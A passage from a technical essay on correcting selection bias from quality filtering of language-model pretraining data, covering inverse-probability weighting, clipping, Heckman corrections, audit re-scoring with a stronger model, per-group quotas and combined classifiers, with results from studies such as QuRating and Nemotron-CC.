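A document with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one with 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one with 0 had a 0.2% chance. The developers wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike their trusted text. *The Pile* (2021) used the same rule with α = 3, which kept 24% of documents, compared with 6% for α = 9. The lower α also raised the minimum retention probability to 12.5%, so the largest weight needed is 8 instead of 512. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared models trained on 40 gigabytes of text at six settings of α and, according to Mohri, found that aggressive filtering can hurt performance.

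*QuRating* (2024) compared two ways of selecting documents by score: sampling at random with higher-rated documents more likely to be drawn, and keeping only the highest-rated documents. A small model rated 260 billion tokens of text on four criteria, and the researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens chosen in different ways. In the random sampling, a document rated two standard deviations higher than another was about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn next. The table gives results for two of the criteria.

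| Selection | Perplexity on held-out pool text | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring ratings | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| Educational value, top-rated only | 10.59 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, sampled by rating | 8.91 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise, top-rated only | 11.54 | 43.9 |
| Required expertise, sampled by rating | 8.93 | 46.0 |

In this experiment, sampling matched or beat the cut-off in average performance for all four criteria, and the models trained on sampled data predicted the pool's text much better.

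### The cost of weighting

Once the retention probabilities are known, weighting each item by 1/π restores the pool's proportions, but a few large weights can make the result very noisy. Imagine a pool of 1,000 articles and 1,000 forum threads from which a filter keeps 900 articles at a rate of 0.9 and 10 threads at a rate of 0.01. Each article gets a weight of 1.11 and each thread a weight of 100. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise average, is

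(Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / 101,111 ≈ 40.

The 910 items therefore carry about as much information as 40, because ten threads stand in for half the pool.

Analysts often clip weights, lowering any weight above a cap to the cap itself. With a cap of 20, the effective sample size rises to 282, but the threads then make up only 17% of the total weight instead of 50%. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the cap reduces the standard error of the estimated pool average from 0.16 to 0.06, but it also shifts the estimate toward the articles' average by a third of the gap between the two groups' averages. Clipping therefore gives a smaller total error only if that gap is less than about 0.44, and the smaller the gap, the less the correction matters in the first place.

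Another common adjustment is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the known size of the pool. *K-ABENA* (2026), which describes a method for leaving examples out of training batches according to their loss, shows that this adjustment introduces a bias proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of examples sampled from those at risk of exclusion. The method also gives each example a minimum chance of selection, since no weight can correct for a chance of zero.

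In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance can drop in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems when some tokens have no chance of selection. They trained Qwen3-8B on about half the tokens in each answer. When they selected a random half and gave each selected token a weight of 2, the model scored 76.8% on MATH, the same as with all tokens. When they used only the first half of each answer, so that later tokens had no chance of selection, it scored 63.3%. A third version, which cut each answer at a random point and weighted the remaining tokens, scored 76.4% and reduced the time spent on training updates by 29%.

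The weights in that third version can be very large. The last token of a 1,000-token answer is kept only if the cut falls at the very end, so its weight is about 1,000. Requiring at least 100 tokens per answer, as Sang and colleagues did, lowers this only to 901. For a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two weighted methods scored 19.0% and 17.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 25.9% when all tokens were used, though results varied so much between runs that the gap could be chance. All of these selections were random, with probabilities that were known exactly, so a developer who has to estimate a proxy model's retention rates will do worse.

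Large weights cause a further problem in language-model training. Giving a document a weight of 100 has much the same effect as repeating it 100 times, and Mohri cites earlier work in which repetition began to help less after about four passes.

### When correction makes a model worse

Even exact weights can harm the trained model. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied this in active learning, where an algorithm picks the most informative items from a pool for people to label. Because the algorithm picks items one at a time and never picks the same item twice, weighting by 1/π needs an adjustment. The mth of M items picked from a pool of N gets the weight

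v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability of picking that item at that step. If the algorithm picks at random, every weight is 1. When it picks 100 items from 1,000, the first gets a weight of 0.55 if it was twice as likely as under random picking, and 1.90 if it was half as likely.

With these weights, the average loss on the chosen items is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole population if every item has some chance of selection. If the algorithm can never pick some items, the estimate is too low by their total loss divided by N. For example, if it can never pick 5% of the pool and the average loss on those items is 4, the estimate is 0.2 too low. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with a small probability and following the algorithm otherwise, which is similar to hold-back.

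Linear regression models trained with the weights did better on new data than those trained without them. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that learned to read handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from the loss estimate but made the network slightly less accurate.

A flexible network fits its training items better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning had been offsetting this bias by picking hard items, which raise the training loss. Correcting only for the choice of hard items therefore leaves the training loss too low. Linear regression hardly overfits, so it had almost no overfitting bias to offset.

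This reasoning suggests that weighting may be more useful for many language-model filters than it was for the digit network. A filter that keeps text the proxy predicts well biases the training loss downward, as overfitting does, so the two biases would add up. Language models also overfit less when they see most documents only once or twice. But neither point has been tested directly, and Farquhar and colleagues studied only small models.

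They recommend weights more confidently for evaluation than for training. The model has already been trained by then, so weighting a biased test set does little harm and usually improves the estimate of the model's error.

### Heckman corrections in neural networks

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) showed with simulated data that weights cannot correct for selection on unobservables. The outcome was a curve plus normally distributed noise, and half of the 2,000 items in the pool entered the training set. Whether an item was kept depended on a recorded feature, an instrument and an unrecorded factor whose correlation with the noise was up to 0.9.

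Howe replaces the linear regression in the second step of Heckman's two-step method with a neural network. For predictions, Howe drops the term that contains the inverse Mills ratio. Howe uses five such networks to produce an average prediction and an interval around it.

A nominal 90% interval should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The table shows how often it did at a correlation of 0.9, for kinds of item with at most a 30% chance of being retained. The last column gives the average error of the predictions, on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

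| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Exact weights | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step correction with an instrument | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Two-step correction without an instrument | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Joint fit without an instrument | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The weights used the true retention probability given everything recorded. They made the predictions worse because, among the retained items, those least likely to be retained had the most unusual noise. By Heckman's formula, a retained item that had a 50% chance of being kept has an outcome 0.36 too high on average, and one that had a 10% chance has an outcome 0.79 too high. Weighting gives the second item five times as much influence as the first.

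Without an instrument, the two-step correction still had higher coverage than uncorrected networks in the same conditions (28.8%), but its predictions were badly wrong. The joint fit, which estimates both equations at once, had much higher coverage only because its intervals were very wide.

Howe also applied an artificial selection rule to real data on house prices and wine quality. When the correlation was set to 0.8, the two-step method had the lowest calibration error in the underrepresented regions of any method that used only the selected data. For house prices the error was 0.051, compared with 0.201 for uncorrected networks and 0.026 for networks trained on the complete data. The rule included an instrument that Howe had created. In published benchmark results, which have no such instrument, 8 of 13 fits gave an implausible correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

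These results come from simulated and tabular data, not language models, and extending the method to text would be difficult. A language model predicts categories (tokens), so it is nonlinear, and *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains that the omitted term in nonlinear models is generally not the inverse Mills ratio. Its alternative is to model the label and the selection jointly, then add predicted labels for the items whose labels are missing. The classifier that predicts those labels was trained on the selected data, so it may repeat the bias.

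A randomised threshold like GPT-3's would provide the instrument that Howe's Heckman correction needs. But a developer who had stored both the scores and the random draws would know every document's retention probability, and could weight the documents by those probabilities instead. The Heckman correction is more useful to someone who has the draws but not the scores, and can measure an outcome for each document.

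### Re-scoring a random audit sample

If the proxy model's scores are themselves wrong, a developer can measure the error by having a stronger model score a small random sample. The corrected average is

average weak score over the pool + average of (strong score − weak score) over the sample.

Suppose the weak score averages 0.40 over the pool. On 1,000 randomly chosen documents, the strong score is 0.06 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected average is 0.46, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.03.

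Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for a wide range of estimates and proved that its confidence intervals are valid however bad the weak model is. The formula for averages is older, and survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the same estimator in training. The method predicts each item's gradient and applies the weight 1/π only to the prediction error, so when predictions are good, the large weights multiply only small errors.

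Good weak scores reduce the number of strong ones needed. If the strong scores had a standard deviation of 1, reaching the same margin of 0.03 with them alone would take 4,000 documents. Poor weak scores can make the estimate noisier than using the strong scores alone. If both sets of scores have the same variance and the sample is a small part of the pool, the weak scores help only when their correlation with the strong ones is above 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this risk by multiplying the weak scores by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of strong scores an audit needs, and warns that treating weak scores as strong ones leads to samples that are too small.

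The sample must come from the whole pool, as in an audit of retention rates, and its documents must be new to the weak model. Song and colleagues found that using the same data to train a model and to correct it produces intervals that are too narrow, because the model's errors look smaller than they are.

Adding 0.06 to every score does not change the ranking, so an overall correction does not change which documents the filter keeps. To improve the filter, the developer has to estimate the error for each group separately and adjust the groups' scores by different amounts. A random sample of 1,000 documents would include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the pool, giving a margin of error of about 0.31 for that group. Drawing 1,000 documents from that group alone reduces the margin to 0.03. These methods do not detect errors that the strong model shares with the weak one.

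### Quotas within groups

A simpler remedy is to rank documents within each group and keep a set share of every group, which removes any penalty that the proxy applies equally to all of a group's documents. The share can differ between groups. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) kept 10% of documents in Chinese, French and German, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish.

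Equal rates are a mistake if one group's text really is less useful. In the earlier example of a proxy with random scoring errors, the top 10% of ordinary items had an average value of 1.24. If a group's true values were all one point lower, its top 10% would average 0.24. Its scores would look exactly like those of a group that was as good as the ordinary items but that the proxy scored one point too low. Retention rates cannot distinguish the two cases, but re-scoring a sample from each group with a stronger model might.

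Quotas also leave the choice within each group to the proxy. In the tests of DRoP, this cancelled most of the benefit. *QuRating* suggests that the same happens with text. Perplexity rose from 8.96 to 10.59 when the researchers took only the documents rated highest for educational value. All the selections kept the original proportions of sources such as Wikipedia, books and code, so the losses must have come from the choice of documents within each source.

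### Combining unlike filters

Classifiers trained on different data make different mistakes, so one may give a high score to a document that another undervalues. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) compares the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores text for educational value, with the DCLM classifier, which scores text for similarity to helpful answers. In one part of Common Crawl, 11.4 million documents got a high rating from at least one of the two classifiers, but only 10.1% of those got a high rating from both.

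To build their dataset, Su and colleagues used the DCLM classifier and two new educational classifiers, each trained on labels from a different large model. They sorted each classifier's scores into 20 equal bands and gave every document the highest of its three bands. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on samples from each band and grouped the bands by how much their text improved its benchmark scores.

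In a test on 13 parts of Common Crawl, the three classifiers combined labelled 25% of the text as high quality, while each alone labelled 9 to 14%. Models trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 on ten tasks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on a single classifier's selection. The developers also stopped applying hand-written rules to documents that a classifier rated highly, after finding that the rules and a perplexity filter together removed 18% of such text. This change raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 57.5.

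Keeping every document that passes at least one filter admits more bad text as well as more good text. If three independent filters each pass 40% of good documents and 5% of bad ones, 78% of the good documents and 14% of the bad ones will pass at least one. Requiring documents to pass all three would admit almost no bad documents, but only 6% of the good ones. *CuraWeb* follows the stricter approach and drops any document that scores too low for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. One model supplies all four scores, so its mistakes on different criteria are unlikely to be independent.

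The permissive approach NVIDIA used in Nemotron-CC can let in low-value text. While developing *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA translated web pages from nine languages into English and found, after training had begun, that the same classifiers gave high scores to some advertisements and everyday conversations. Combining filters cannot recover text that all of them undervalue, and it does not always improve on the best single filter. In *QuRating*, a mixture of text selected by each of the four criteria averaged 45.7, a point below text selected for educational value alone, perhaps because a quarter of the mixture came from the least useful criterion.

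### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the text is missing. The table lists the main causes, with costs from the experiments where they exist.

| Cause | Remedy | Extra computation | Effect on average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict threshold removes a whole kind of text | Random hold-back or a randomised threshold | Almost none | None or a gain in *QuRating*; probably a small loss for short training runs |
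| Retention rates differ by known amounts | Weighting, with clipping if necessary | Almost none | More noise; a slight loss for neural networks in active learning |
| Retention depends on unrecorded merit | Heckman correction with an instrument | A selection model and an outcome for every retained item | Unknown for language models |
| The proxy marks down a whole group | Re-scoring a sample, then adjusted scores or quotas | A strong model on a few thousand documents | A gain if the penalty was a mistake, a loss if it was deserved |
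| The proxy misjudges documents within a group | A second, different classifier | Another pass over the pool | A gain of about one point for Su and colleagues |

An audit is cheap enough to do first. Scoring 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost about 35 dollars at the prices used in the 46-million-dollar estimate for labelling FineWeb-Edu.

Another classifier can require much more computation. Rating the 260 billion tokens for *QuRating* took 520 hours on an H100 chip. Scoring a token takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on it, so the ratings took almost three times as much computation as training one model on the 30 billion selected tokens. The best selection only matched the performance of 50% more random data, so the ratings would have taken more computation than they saved in a single training run. They are worthwhile when developers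 reuse them for many models or for a much larger one.

Removing the filter would also remove its bias, though training would take far more computation. In Mohri's experiments, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than on any of five filtered versions. But for a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, overtaking even a moderately strict filter is estimated to take around 10³⁰ operations, enough to train a trillion-parameter model on the entire pool about 700 times.
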